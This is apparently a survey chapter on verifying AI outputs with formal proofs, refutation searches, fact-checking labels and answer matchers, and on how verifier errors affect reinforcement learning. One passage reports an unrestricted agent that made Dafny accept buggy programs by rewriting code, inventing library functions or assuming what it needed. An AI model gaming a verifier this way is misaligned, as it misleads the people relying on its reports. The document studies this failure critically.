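Lahiri tested the pipeline on 103 HumanEval tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The programs are short, with a median of seven lines. GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier project, and some check very little. The assertion for an encryption function, for example, requires only that the output be as long as the input, so proving that a program meets it doesn't show that the program encrypts anything properly.

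The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The agent could restart from step 1 up to five times, with ten rounds of proof repair each time.

| Programs | Proof found | Refutation found | Neither found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 103 correct | 72 | 6 | 26 |
| 103 buggy | 5 | 47 | 52 |

Each row adds up to 104 because one correct program and one buggy program had both a proof and a refutation. The two searches probably used different translations in these cases, since every fresh start produces a new one. The combined pipeline doesn't detect such conflicts because it looks for a proof only if it finds no refutation. This order gave the right verdict on the buggy program and the wrong one on the correct program. In total, the pipeline gave 128 verdicts, of which 118 (92%) were right, and left 78 programs undecided.

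Lahiri traced the cause of every wrong result. All six refutations of correct programs used real counterexamples to the assertion, with inputs that the docstring didn't exclude. One function returns 2ⁿ modulo p, and the agent chose p = −1. Another converts a number to binary and fails on −3. Dafny's proofs are valid, but the functions probably weren't meant to handle such inputs.

Three of the five proofs of buggy programs have the opposite problem, a precondition that is too strict. In two, the agent assumed that a list contained only whole numbers, but the bug appears only with other numbers. In the fourth, the agent had to define Python's "max" and copied the loop from the buggy program, which adds 1 to the largest element. The definition and the program agreed because they had the same bug. The fifth proof seems to be right and the benchmark wrong. That program fails only on negative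 numbers, which the docstring rules out, but one of the benchmark's tests uses a negative number.

A second version of the pipeline translates the programs into C and uses CBMC, a bounded model checker, to look for a failing run. It found counterexamples for 65 of the buggy programs (63%, compared with 46% for Dafny) and 7 of the correct ones. Its precision was about the same as Dafny's (90% and 89%). But this version can't prove a program correct, and it may do less well on larger programs, where bounded search gets slower as calls nest more deeply.

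Lahiri also tried two simpler methods. In the first, a language model read the program, the assertion and the docstring's assumptions about inputs, then judged whether the program was correct. It never abstained. Of the 49 programs it accepted, 47 were correct, so its approvals were about as reliable as Dafny's proofs. But it rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs, and more than a third of its rejections were wrong.

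In the second, an agent had to write a Dafny program that passed the verifier, with no fixed stages and no restrictions on what it could change. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the unsound proofs it had rewritten the code, in 35% it had restated the goal using library functions it made up, and in 8% it had assumed something it needed. Dafny was still sound, but the proofs were about other programs or other claims.

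### What a missing proof is worth

The earlier formula for a failed proof assumed that a false statement never gets a proof. That holds for formal statements, but five buggy programs got a proof through faulty translation or, in one case, a faulty label. A more general formula allows for this:

P(correct given no proof) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct (t in the earlier formula), r is the share of correct outputs that get a proof, and f is the share of wrong outputs that get one. In Lahiri's experiment, r is 72/103 and f is 5/103. Dafny found no proof for 31 correct programs and 98 buggy ones, so a program without a proof had a 24% chance (31/129) of being correct.

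That figure depends on half of the programs being buggy. If nine in ten were correct (927 out of 1,030), the same rates would leave 279 correct programs and 98 buggy ones without a proof, and an unproven program would have a 74% chance of being correct. A pipeline that rejected every unproven program would then be wrong in about three out of four rejections.

The chance also depends on the prover. Lahiri repeated the experiment with three weaker models, and the formula gives the last two columns:

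| Agent | Correct programs proved | Buggy programs proved | Unproven program is correct, if half are | Unproven program is correct, if nine in ten are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 of 103 | 5 of 103 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 of 103 | 12 of 103 | 41% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 of 103 | 38 of 103 | 42% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 103 | 2 of 103 | 48% | 89% |
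| Unrestricted agent | 98% | 98% | 50% | 90% |

A missing proof from Claude Haiku 4.5 is almost no evidence of a bug, because the model rarely proves anything. One from the unrestricted agent is no evidence, because the agent proves correct and buggy programs equally often. GPT-5 mini proves more of the correct programs than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its missing proofs are slightly weaker evidence because it also proves so many buggy ones.

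The chance that a program without a proof is correct also depends on the type of program. Among the 26 tasks where the program passes a function as an argument to another function, such as Python's "filter", GPT-5.6 Sol proved 22 of the correct programs and none of the buggy ones. If half of such programs are correct, one without a proof has a 13% chance of being correct. Among the nine tasks that import modules or use other hard-to-model library functions, it proved three correct programs and two buggy ones, so the chance under the same assumption is 46%. Nine tasks are too few for a precise figure, but applying the 24% average to both groups would overestimate the chance for the first and underestimate it for the second.

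A failed search for a refutation is evidence that the program is correct. After both searches, 26 correct programs and 52 buggy ones remained undecided, so the failed refutation search raises the chance that an undecided program is correct from 24% to 33%. If nine in ten programs are correct, the chance rises from 74% to 82%.

Without these joint counts, one could estimate how often both searches fail by multiplying their failure rates, which gives 35% where the true figure is 33%. Multiplying assumes that the two searches fail independently among correct programs, and likewise among buggy ones. This is doubtful because both searches rely on the same model, library definitions and translation of the program, so a library that the agent can't describe properly will tend to make both fail. Both searches had their lowest success rates on tasks with imported modules, where three of nine correct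 programs were proved and one of nine buggy programs was refuted.

In this experiment the dependence can't make much difference. The search for a refutation almost never refutes a correct program, and the search for a proof almost never proves a buggy one correct, so the answer would stay between 31% and 38% even with the most extreme overlap. Dependence matters more when a pipeline repeats the same search. If the agent can't describe a library, ten failed proof attempts are hardly more informative than one.

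By the same arithmetic, refutations become less reliable when fewer programs are buggy. When half of the programs are buggy, 47 of 53 refutations are right. If nine in ten were correct, the pipeline would refute 54 correct programs and 47 buggy ones, so most of its refutations would be wrong. All six refutations of correct programs in the experiment came from inputs that the docstring failed to exclude. Someone who knows what the function is for could probably spot most such inputs, so it makes sense to check the input before rejecting the program.

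### Steps in a mathematical argument

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's mathematics while the model is still working on a problem. When the model reaches an important step, a second model translates it into Lean. The translation must compile, and the first model must judge that a back-translation means the same as the original step. A prover then tries to prove the step and its negation in parallel. In the main experiments, translation and proof search each get up to four attempts.

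Hermes returns one of three results: the prover proved the step, the prover proved its negation, or verification failed. After a failure, the model doesn't have to treat the step as false and may carry on with its argument, try another approach, or check the step itself.

The third state has two causes, though. Either Hermes couldn't produce an acceptable translation, or the prover could neither prove nor disprove the translation. Rewording the step would make sense in the first case, and breaking it into smaller steps in the second, but the model can't choose between these if it gets the same message for both.

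An experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 on HARDMath2, a set of difficult problems, suggests that translation failures are common and that more proof attempts help little without a good translation. With one translation attempt per step, increasing the number of proof attempts from 1 to 16 raised the share of correct final answers only from 15.6% to 16.6%. With four translation attempts, the same increase raised it from 23.7% to 31.8%.

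Ospanov and colleagues report coverage of 87% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, and 76% on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition. They use "coverage" to mean the share of translated steps for which the prover found a proof. Steps that Hermes failed to translate don't count, so the share of all submitted steps that get a proof may be lower.

Human experts also compared 100 translated steps from each benchmark with the originals. They judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Half the steps in each sample had proofs, but the paper does not report accuracy separately for proven and unproven steps. It is therefore unclear how many of the unproven steps were mistranslated, or how many of the proofs were of the wrong statement.

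The unproven steps were concentrated in certain subjects. Geometry made up 30 of the 100 sampled steps that had no proof, but only 7 of the 100 that had one. Lean's library has over 56,000 entries for algebra and about 5,800 for geometry. An unproven step in geometry is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than one in algebra.

### Sending the undecided cases to people

*Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the three-way scheme to backend services, the programs that manage an app's accounts, payments and records. Language models translate the code from Scala into Lean and turn its documentation into theorems. One theorem might be that a withdrawal larger than the balance returns an error and leaves the records unchanged. A model tries to prove each theorem and, if it fails, tries to prove the negation. If that fails too,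 the theorem goes to a person.

On four projects with no deliberate bugs, DeepSeek-R1 proved 100 of 168 theorems about single operations and 72 of 125 about database tables. It left 121 theorems (41%) unproved. The researchers had checked the inputs to the proof stage by hand, so most of the unproved theorems were presumably true.

Xu and colleagues then planted 11 bugs. They report that counterexamples found eight, but their detailed results show only five found that way. Three other bugs kept the model from writing a theorem that matched the documentation, and the model flagged the mismatch before any proof search. The last three went undetected and remained among the undecided theorems. One of them made the bank record a withdrawal as a positive amount instead of a negative one, which a single test could have exposed. Anyone given the undecided theorems therefore has to look for real bugs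 among many true statements.

### When a language model gives the third answer

Some systems must answer "true", "false" or "unknown", so they can't simply report that both searches failed. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write three arguments for each logic question. The first is that the statement follows from the premises, and the second is that its negation does. Each of these includes a Lean proof. The third is that neither follows, and it has no proof for Lean to check.

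During training, the model receives separate rewards for judging each case correctly, for proofs that Lean accepts, and for consistency. If the right answer is "true" and the model outputs "true" but its proof fails, it receives the judgement reward but not the proof reward. The argument for "unknown" never receives a proof reward. Chen and colleagues state that two failed proof attempts don't certify "unknown".

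For each question, the system attempts one proof and repairs it up to three times using Lean's error messages. If it still has no proof, it uses the model's own choice among the three answers. An answer of "true" may rest on a proof or only on the model's judgement, while "unknown" always rests on judgement. A pipeline that uses such a system should record whether each answer was proved.

With training and repairs, Qwen3-8B answered 96.5% of questions correctly across six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for the untrained model on the same translated questions. But the researchers kept questions whose correct answer was true or false only if Lean had accepted a proof of that answer. The test therefore leaves out statements whose proofs nobody had found, which are the ones most likely to be wrongly labelled "unknown".

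Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, use no prover at all. Their method, CGD-PD, asks a language model about a statement and its negation and exploits the fact that the two answers must match. If one is true, the other is false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. It works as follows:

1. The model labels the statement and its negation. If the labels match and aren't both "unknown", the method returns the answer.
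2. If a label is "unknown", the model looks again and must name the missing premise if it keeps that label.
3. If only one side now has a definite label, that label determines the answer for both.
4. If both sides are still "unknown", the model answers a yes-or-no question about each: do the premises entail it? One "yes" and one "no" settle the matter. Two "no" answers leave the statement "unknown", and so do two "yes" answers, which contradict each other.
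5. If both sides have definite labels that conflict, the model chooses between them in a final call.

Searching for a proof and a refutation together is meant to separate statements that the premises neither prove nor refute from those the model was merely unsure about. Huang and colleagues tested this on 204 FOLIO problems written as logical formulas. The models had to answer without showing their reasoning, so they probably scored well below their best.

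| Model and method | Correct answers | Settled statements labelled "unknown" | Open statements labelled true or false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 63.7% | 41.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, CGD-PD | 68.1% | 36.3% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | 42.2% | 72.6% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CGD-PD | 49.0% | 53.3% | 21 |

Both models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave definite answers to eight more statements that were open. The method averaged between four and five calls per problem, and the researchers didn't compare it with asking the original question that many times. Matching answers are much weaker evidence than a proof, because a model that misreads a premise can misread it the same way both times.

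### When trying the negation finds nothing new

*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) reports a case where also searching for a refutation didn't help. TLA+ is a language for describing systems such as distributed databases. In the paper's method, a language model splits a theorem into smaller claims, and automatic provers check that these claims together imply the theorem. The system then tries to prove each claim, splitting it further if necessary.

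Zhou and Tripakis added a step that tried to prove the negation of each smaller claim, so that the system could discard a bad split early. On their benchmark of 119 theorems, this step caught no bad claims that the existing checks had missed. They suggest that the model may rarely propose plainly false claims, or that the check that the claims imply the theorem may already catch the bad splits.

The second explanation is doubtful for the claims this step was meant to catch. If a claim's negation is provable, the claim implies every theorem, so in principle it passes the check. Such a claim would normally be noticed later, when the system failed to prove it.

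The provers may also have been too weak to refute false claims. They had at most 45 seconds per task, and they once failed to confirm a valid split in which one of the smaller claims was the theorem's contrapositive (for a theorem "if A, then B", the equivalent statement "if not B, then not A"). In Lahiri's experiment, by contrast, half of the programs were buggy and a language model proposed the failing inputs, so there were more errors to find and a better way to find them.

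## Checking facts and informal arguments without a formal proof

Much of what AI systems write can't be translated into formal logic. To check it, a pipeline may look for sources that support each claim, or have a language model judge an argument written in ordinary language. Both methods can confuse a false claim with one that merely lacks support.

### One true claim and four searches

Suppose a chatbot writes that a village library opened in 1911. This is true, but the only record of the date is in a local newspaper that nobody has put online. The pipeline extracts the claim, searches for sources and has a language model compare them with the claim. The search could turn out in four ways:

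| What the search returns | What this means | Counterpart in a formal check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the library | No source retrieved | The search stopped before it found a proof |
| A page about the library that gives no opening date | The sources are silent | The premises leave the claim open |
| One page that gives 1911 and one that gives 1912 | The sources conflict | The premises contradict one another |
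| One page that gives 1912 | The sources contradict the claim | The premises contradict the claim |

Only the last result counts against the claim, and it is weaker than a logical refutation because the page may be wrong, as it is in this example.

Suppose the search returns nothing. A pipeline with only two labels, "supported" and "false", labels the claim "false". If the chatbot made ten claims and sources support the other nine, the answer scores 90%, the same as if the chatbot had invented the date. If the pipeline then asks for a correction, the chatbot may delete a true sentence or replace the right date with a wrong one.

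Missing evidence counts against a claim if the sources should have contained it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests models on this distinction, allows a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. The closed-world assumption needs the same condition. If a complete register of the libraries opened in 1911 didn't list this one, the claim would be false. A partial register, or one for a neighbouring county, wouldn't show that.

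### What "not enough information" covers

FEVER (2018), a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, uses three labels: "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) points out that the last label describes the claim together with the evidence supplied, so adding a page can change it. The label doesn't show whether the search found nothing or found pages that leave the claim open. FEVER also has no label for conflicting sources, so *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, added "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

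Recent systems still define their labels differently. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses one label, "not enough evidence", both when sources don't address a claim and when they conflict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that lack substantive evidence. It places the burden of proof on the claim, so "refute" means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting it. That is a defensible policy, but a reader who sees only the label will probably take it to mean "false". Raters for *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, instead mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise. The library claim could therefore count as refuted in one evaluation and true in another.

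### How well models keep the labels apart

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tests Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The model first received small collections of passages chosen from the datasets' own evidence, and then the full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia.

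Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", the model got 49 right with the small collections and only 14 with the full one. In 48 of the 51 errors with the full collection, it answered "supported" or "refuted". The small collections had made the task easy, since for 39 of the 65 claims they contained nothing on the subject. Once the search returned related pages, the model usually treated them as settling the claim. (Some of these answers may be right, if the full collection contains evidence that the annotators missed.)

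The model also made the opposite mistake. With the small collections, it returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases it had the complete evidence. The causes varied:

- In 15 cases, the model itself abstained. For example, it had a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, but didn't accept this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The dataset's annotators did, though a film can be both.
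- In the other 18, the model gave a verdict but the program's validation rules replaced it. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Larger models didn't solve the problem. When ten open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters judged identical evidence, they returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The smallest model abstained least often. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 300 AVeriTeC claims with fixed evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same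 family judged only 156 correctly, mainly because it abstained more. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, leaving only unrelated passages, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly from memory. Neither study included the leading commercial models, which may do better.

Training examples also affect how well a model recognises insufficient evidence. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder instead of evidence. It then scored perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but recognised none of 54 cases where the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. It labelled most of these claims "supported". After training on related but insufficient passages, it recognised 69%. A good score on the "not enough information" label may therefore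 show only that a model can tell when the search returned nothing.

Overall accuracy can hide a verifier's failure to recognize unproven claims. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) describes a verifier with 72% accuracy that identified none of the "not enough information" claims correctly. A new decision rule recovered some of them but also discarded correct verdicts. Accuracy fell to 69%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the old rule.

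### Scoring long answers

To score a long answer, a pipeline usually splits it into short claims and reports the share that sources support. FActScore, an influential method from 2023, labels each claim supported or not supported. According to *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), VeriScore (2024) uses three labels, but its faster successor uses only two.

Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, it labelled 68.4% of the claims supported, 30.5% unverifiable and 1.2% refuted. With only two labels, almost 32% of the claims would count as "not supported", although the checker found evidence against fewer than one in 25 of those. Leaving out the unverifiable claims would give a score of about 98% and hide the 30.5% that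 the checker could neither support nor refute.

The refuted share is uncertain. A person reviewed 99 of the checker's verdicts, 33 with each label, and judged only 24 of the claims to be refuted. The 68.4% also excludes the roughly 43% of subjects without a Wikipedia article, and obscure true claims about those subjects are the most likely to lack a source.

The choice of verifier can matter as much as the number of labels. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, two automatic verifiers checked the same 2,000 claims. One found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%. They agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases.

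### Critical errors and justification gaps

Informal proofs raise the same problem, because a step may be wrong, or it may be right but poorly justified. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built this distinction into a system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A language model writes a solution, and then the same model, given different instructions, checks it for both kinds of fault.

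A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. An example is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 2 > 1 and 5 > 0 because 2 − 5 is less than 1 − 0. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is allowed.

A critical error makes an argument invalid, but the conclusion may still be true. With A = 5, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 1, the faulty inference gives 3 > 0, which is correct. A checker is right to reject the step, but it would need a separate refutation to label the conclusion "false".

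The revision loop treats the faults differently:

1. After a critical error, the verifier skips every later step that depends on it, but still checks independent parts, such as other cases in the proof. After a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest.
2. The verifier lists all the faults in a report. An optional review removes any that aren't real.
3. The solver corrects the errors and fills the gaps. If it disagrees with an item, it can rewrite the passage to make it clearer.
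4. The verifier checks the new version, and the loop repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist.

The solver thus gets a chance to fill a gap, but a solution can still be rejected over a true step that the solver never manages to justify. With each of three models, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Huang and Yang report that the verifier seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags gaps that mathematicians wouldn't consider gaps. They didn't measure how often either happens.

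Later tests were less favourable. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the system accepted solutions to 28 of 30 harder problems, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. In the paper's own single run, the system accepted 15 solutions, and an automatic grader with reference solutions found 14 correct. The cited evaluation allowed up to 100 attempts per problem, which gave wrong solutions many more chances to pass.

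The wrong solution in Dang and colleagues' run included an admission that the final step was unproved. In 20 further checks, the verifier accepted it six times. Without the admission, the verifier never accepted the solution. Dang and colleagues conclude that the admission led the verifier to check only whether the partial results were true. At a 30% acceptance rate, a solution would pass five independent checks only about once in 400 tries, but a system that keeps trying will eventually accept some.

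### How reliably models judge a gap

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats a gap as serious if filling it needs a new idea, such as another lemma or a missing case, and as harmless if a competent grader could fill it with routine algebra or a standard lemma. The verifier must also state what remains to be proved, rather than just writing "not shown".

Models often find a fault but misjudge how serious it is. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of teaching assistants agreed on 87% of their ratings of solution quality, while a language model agreed with the two groups on only 67% and 63%. The model often identified a real mistake but graded it more harshly than the assistants did, and it penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found errors in the other direction. Of 64 large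 disagreements between judging models and experts, 26 concerned the severity of an error, often because the model gave undeserved partial credit. In another 20, the model was too lenient about logical gaps. Experts don't always agree either, so some of the disagreement probably arises because the boundaries between levels of severity are unclear.

A wrong label affects the rest of the check. A sample report in *Discover and Prove* (2026) calls one argument "invalid" but classifies it as a justification gap. Under Huang and Yang's rules, the verifier would then assume the argument's conclusion is true and continue checking.

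Dang and colleagues' system rewrites important gaps as separate statements instead of relying on the label. It tries to prove each statement and its negation without showing the solver the original proof. A proof of the negation shows that the solution needs a different approach. If neither attempt succeeds, the statement stays "ambiguous". With the same model and a large computing budget, the system scored 55% on the 30 harder problems with this stage and 34.3% without it. But a language model also grades these proofs, so a "proved" negation may be false.

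Removing the original proof may help less than Dang and colleagues suggest. The system settled 30 of 73 statements in isolation and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the full problem. Only 10 of the original 30 were among those 25, which they take as evidence that the extra context does harm. But the system also settled 15 of the 43 statements it had not settled in isolation. That rate is slightly higher (35% versus 33%), so much of the change could be chance variation between runs.

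### Trying to falsify the decisive claims

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, use refutation to choose between several answers to the same problem. Their method, CLR, works as follows:

1. A model solves the problem several times. After each solution, it lists five intermediate claims whose failure would undermine the answer.
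2. In a new call, the same model sees only the problem and these claims, and tries to falsify each one.
3. The solution's weight is the share of claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. If all five survive, the weight is 1. If four survive, it is about 0.33, and if three survive, about 0.08.
4. CLR adds up the weights for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

An answer that only a minority of solutions give can therefore win. For example, if five solutions with three surviving claims each give one answer, they total 0.39, while three solutions with four surviving claims each that give another answer total 0.98.

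Xu and colleagues compared CLR with a simple majority vote, using 64 model calls for each. Across four models and four sets of competition problems, CLR was more accurate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, equal in one and slightly worse in one. The largest gain was from 76.67% to 88.75%. Some of the gains required more computation, since one model generated 22% to 48% more text with CLR.

CLR's labels don't clearly separate false claims from unproven ones. A surviving claim is labeled "VALID", which the paper says means only "not refuted by this assessment". Missing verdicts also count as "not refuted". The model is instructed to look for unjustified inferences as well as contradictions and counterexamples, so a true claim can count as refuted because its support is missing. This risk is greater because the model isn't given the reasoning that led to the claim. The paper doesn't report how often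 the individual verdicts are right.

CLR rests on the idea that refuting is easier than constructing a solution, because one decisive flaw is enough. Xu and colleagues call this an "inductive bias", a useful assumption, and don't claim it always holds. Refuting one claim may well be easier than solving a whole problem, but it isn't necessarily easier than verifying the same claim. For a "there exists" claim, which a single example can prove, refuting can be much harder than verifying.

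The experiments don't test whether asking a model to refute claims works better than asking it to confirm them, because no version of CLR asks for confirmation. The gains may come from checking important claims separately, however the question is worded. Lahiri's Dafny pipeline proved correct programs more often than it refuted buggy ones, which is also evidence against a general advantage for refutation. Errors also get much harder for other models to detect when a stronger model makes them, according to a study of fifteen models that Pavlíček and colleagues cite.

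A verifier can also achieve a high detection rate just by being strict, since one that rejected every proof would catch all the flawed ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step verifier that caught all ten flawed proofs but confirmed only eight of eleven valid ones. The verifier marked the other three as flawed or open because they relied on unstated conventions.

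Asking about support and refutation separately avoids forcing every claim into one of CLR's two labels. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses one prompt to get an answer of "verified" or "cannot verify" and another to get "refuted" or "cannot refute". If the model can't justify a true claim, it can answer "cannot verify" and "cannot refute", and the pipeline can record the claim as undecided.

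## How often correct outputs are rejected, and what it costs

Many verifiers, such as answer matchers and test suites, return only "pass" or "fail" and can't mark an output as undecided, so a correct output that doesn't pass counts as wrong. A verifier's false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Measured rates range from under 1% to well over 50%.

### Measured rates

A rule-based answer matcher uses fixed rules to decide whether a model's final answer equals a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on answers to questions from four maths training sets. It used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard for correctness, and these agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

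Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the matcher accepts, so the false-rejection rate is 1 minus recall. In mathematics, precision was about 0.99 or higher, but average recall was only 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, recall was 0.35 to 0.58.

Gupta and Joshi collect further measurements in their survey, and the last three rows below come from there:

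| Verifier | Tested on | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based matchers | Four maths training sets | 7% to 14% on average | Rate not given; precision about 0.99 |
| Rule-based matchers | General science | 42% to 65% | Rate not given; precision at least 0.98 |
| Rule-based matcher | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
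| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Answers with artificially corrupted negatives | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Other verifiers reject even more. Amazon's policy checker, when it used a single translation, failed to approve 72% of correct answers, and the judging model in Lahiri's experiment rejected 56 of 103 correct programs.

A checker's settings, as well as its type, affect how often it rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths matchers received the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers.

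Some papers instead report the share of rejections that are mistaken. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a small model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 maths problems. A matcher called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the right format. Two other language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found that the models had misjudged one.

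The matcher's false-rejection rate was about 10% or more. The model wrote about a million answers, so the matcher accepted at most about 774,000. Adding the 87,000 correct answers it rejected gives at most 861,000 correct answers in total. The 38.5% figure is not the share of correct answers that the matcher rejected, although the paper's abstract can give that impression.

### Why verifiers reject hard and unusual work

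Matchers reject correct answers mainly because of how the model writes them. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle, but the matcher has no rule for converting between them. Xu and colleagues found that answers containing ordinary words caused the most false rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

Correct answers from stronger models can be rejected more often, because these models solve harder problems, whose answers are often longer and can take more forms. Huang and colleagues found lower recall on answers from two reasoning models than on answers from weaker models.

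Verifiers without a reference answer can fail in a different way, by rejecting many correct answers to hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, verification in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the quarter of problems the models solved least often, and 0.6% in the quarter they solved most often.

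The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, their own solutions are more often wrong, and they then reject correct answers that disagree with them. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake, which makes it a major cause, but most of the false rejections must have had other causes.

A pipeline that keeps only accepted outputs therefore discards much of its best work. At those rates, if it started with equal numbers of correct answers from the hardest and easiest quarters, it would keep about one hard answer for every two easy ones.

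### What errors do to the training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

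Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever else is true of the answer. Suppose also that a share s of the answers are correct. Then:

1. A correct answer earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference is 1 − a − b, or J for short.
2. The average reward in the group is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, which equals a + sJ.
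3. The expected advantage of a correct answer is (1 − b) − (a + sJ) = (1 − s)J. For a wrong answer it is a − (a + sJ) = −sJ.
4. A perfect verifier has J = 1, which gives advantages of 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − b.

For example, suppose 40% of the answers are correct, a = 5% and b = 25%, so J = 0.7. The average reward is 0.75 for correct answers, 0.05 for wrong ones, and 0.33 for the whole group. The average advantages are therefore 0.42 for correct answers and −0.28 for wrong ones, compared with 0.6 and −0.4 with a perfect verifier.

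GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the errors change that standard deviation too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by this standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.47, so the signal is 73% of its full size rather than 70%.

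The sign of J determines whether training improves or worsens accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with J above 0 is slower than training with a perfect verifier but eventually reaches the same accuracy. At J = 0 there is no learning, and below 0 wrong answers come to dominate. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors, training switched from helping to hurting at J = 0, as predicted.

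But a real training run has to stop at some point, so slower learning can mean a worse model. In that experiment, Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, so false acceptances did somewhat more harm at the same J.

If the verifier rejects every answer in a group, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. False rejections make this more common on hard questions, where the group may contain only one or two correct answers. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no answer to 50% of the questions, while their language-model check accepted none for 35%.

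TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the matcher has rejected, to find any that are correct. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with the matcher alone reached an average accuracy of 51.82%, while a copy trained with TinyV added reached 54.46%.

| Benchmark | Matcher alone | With TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
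| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

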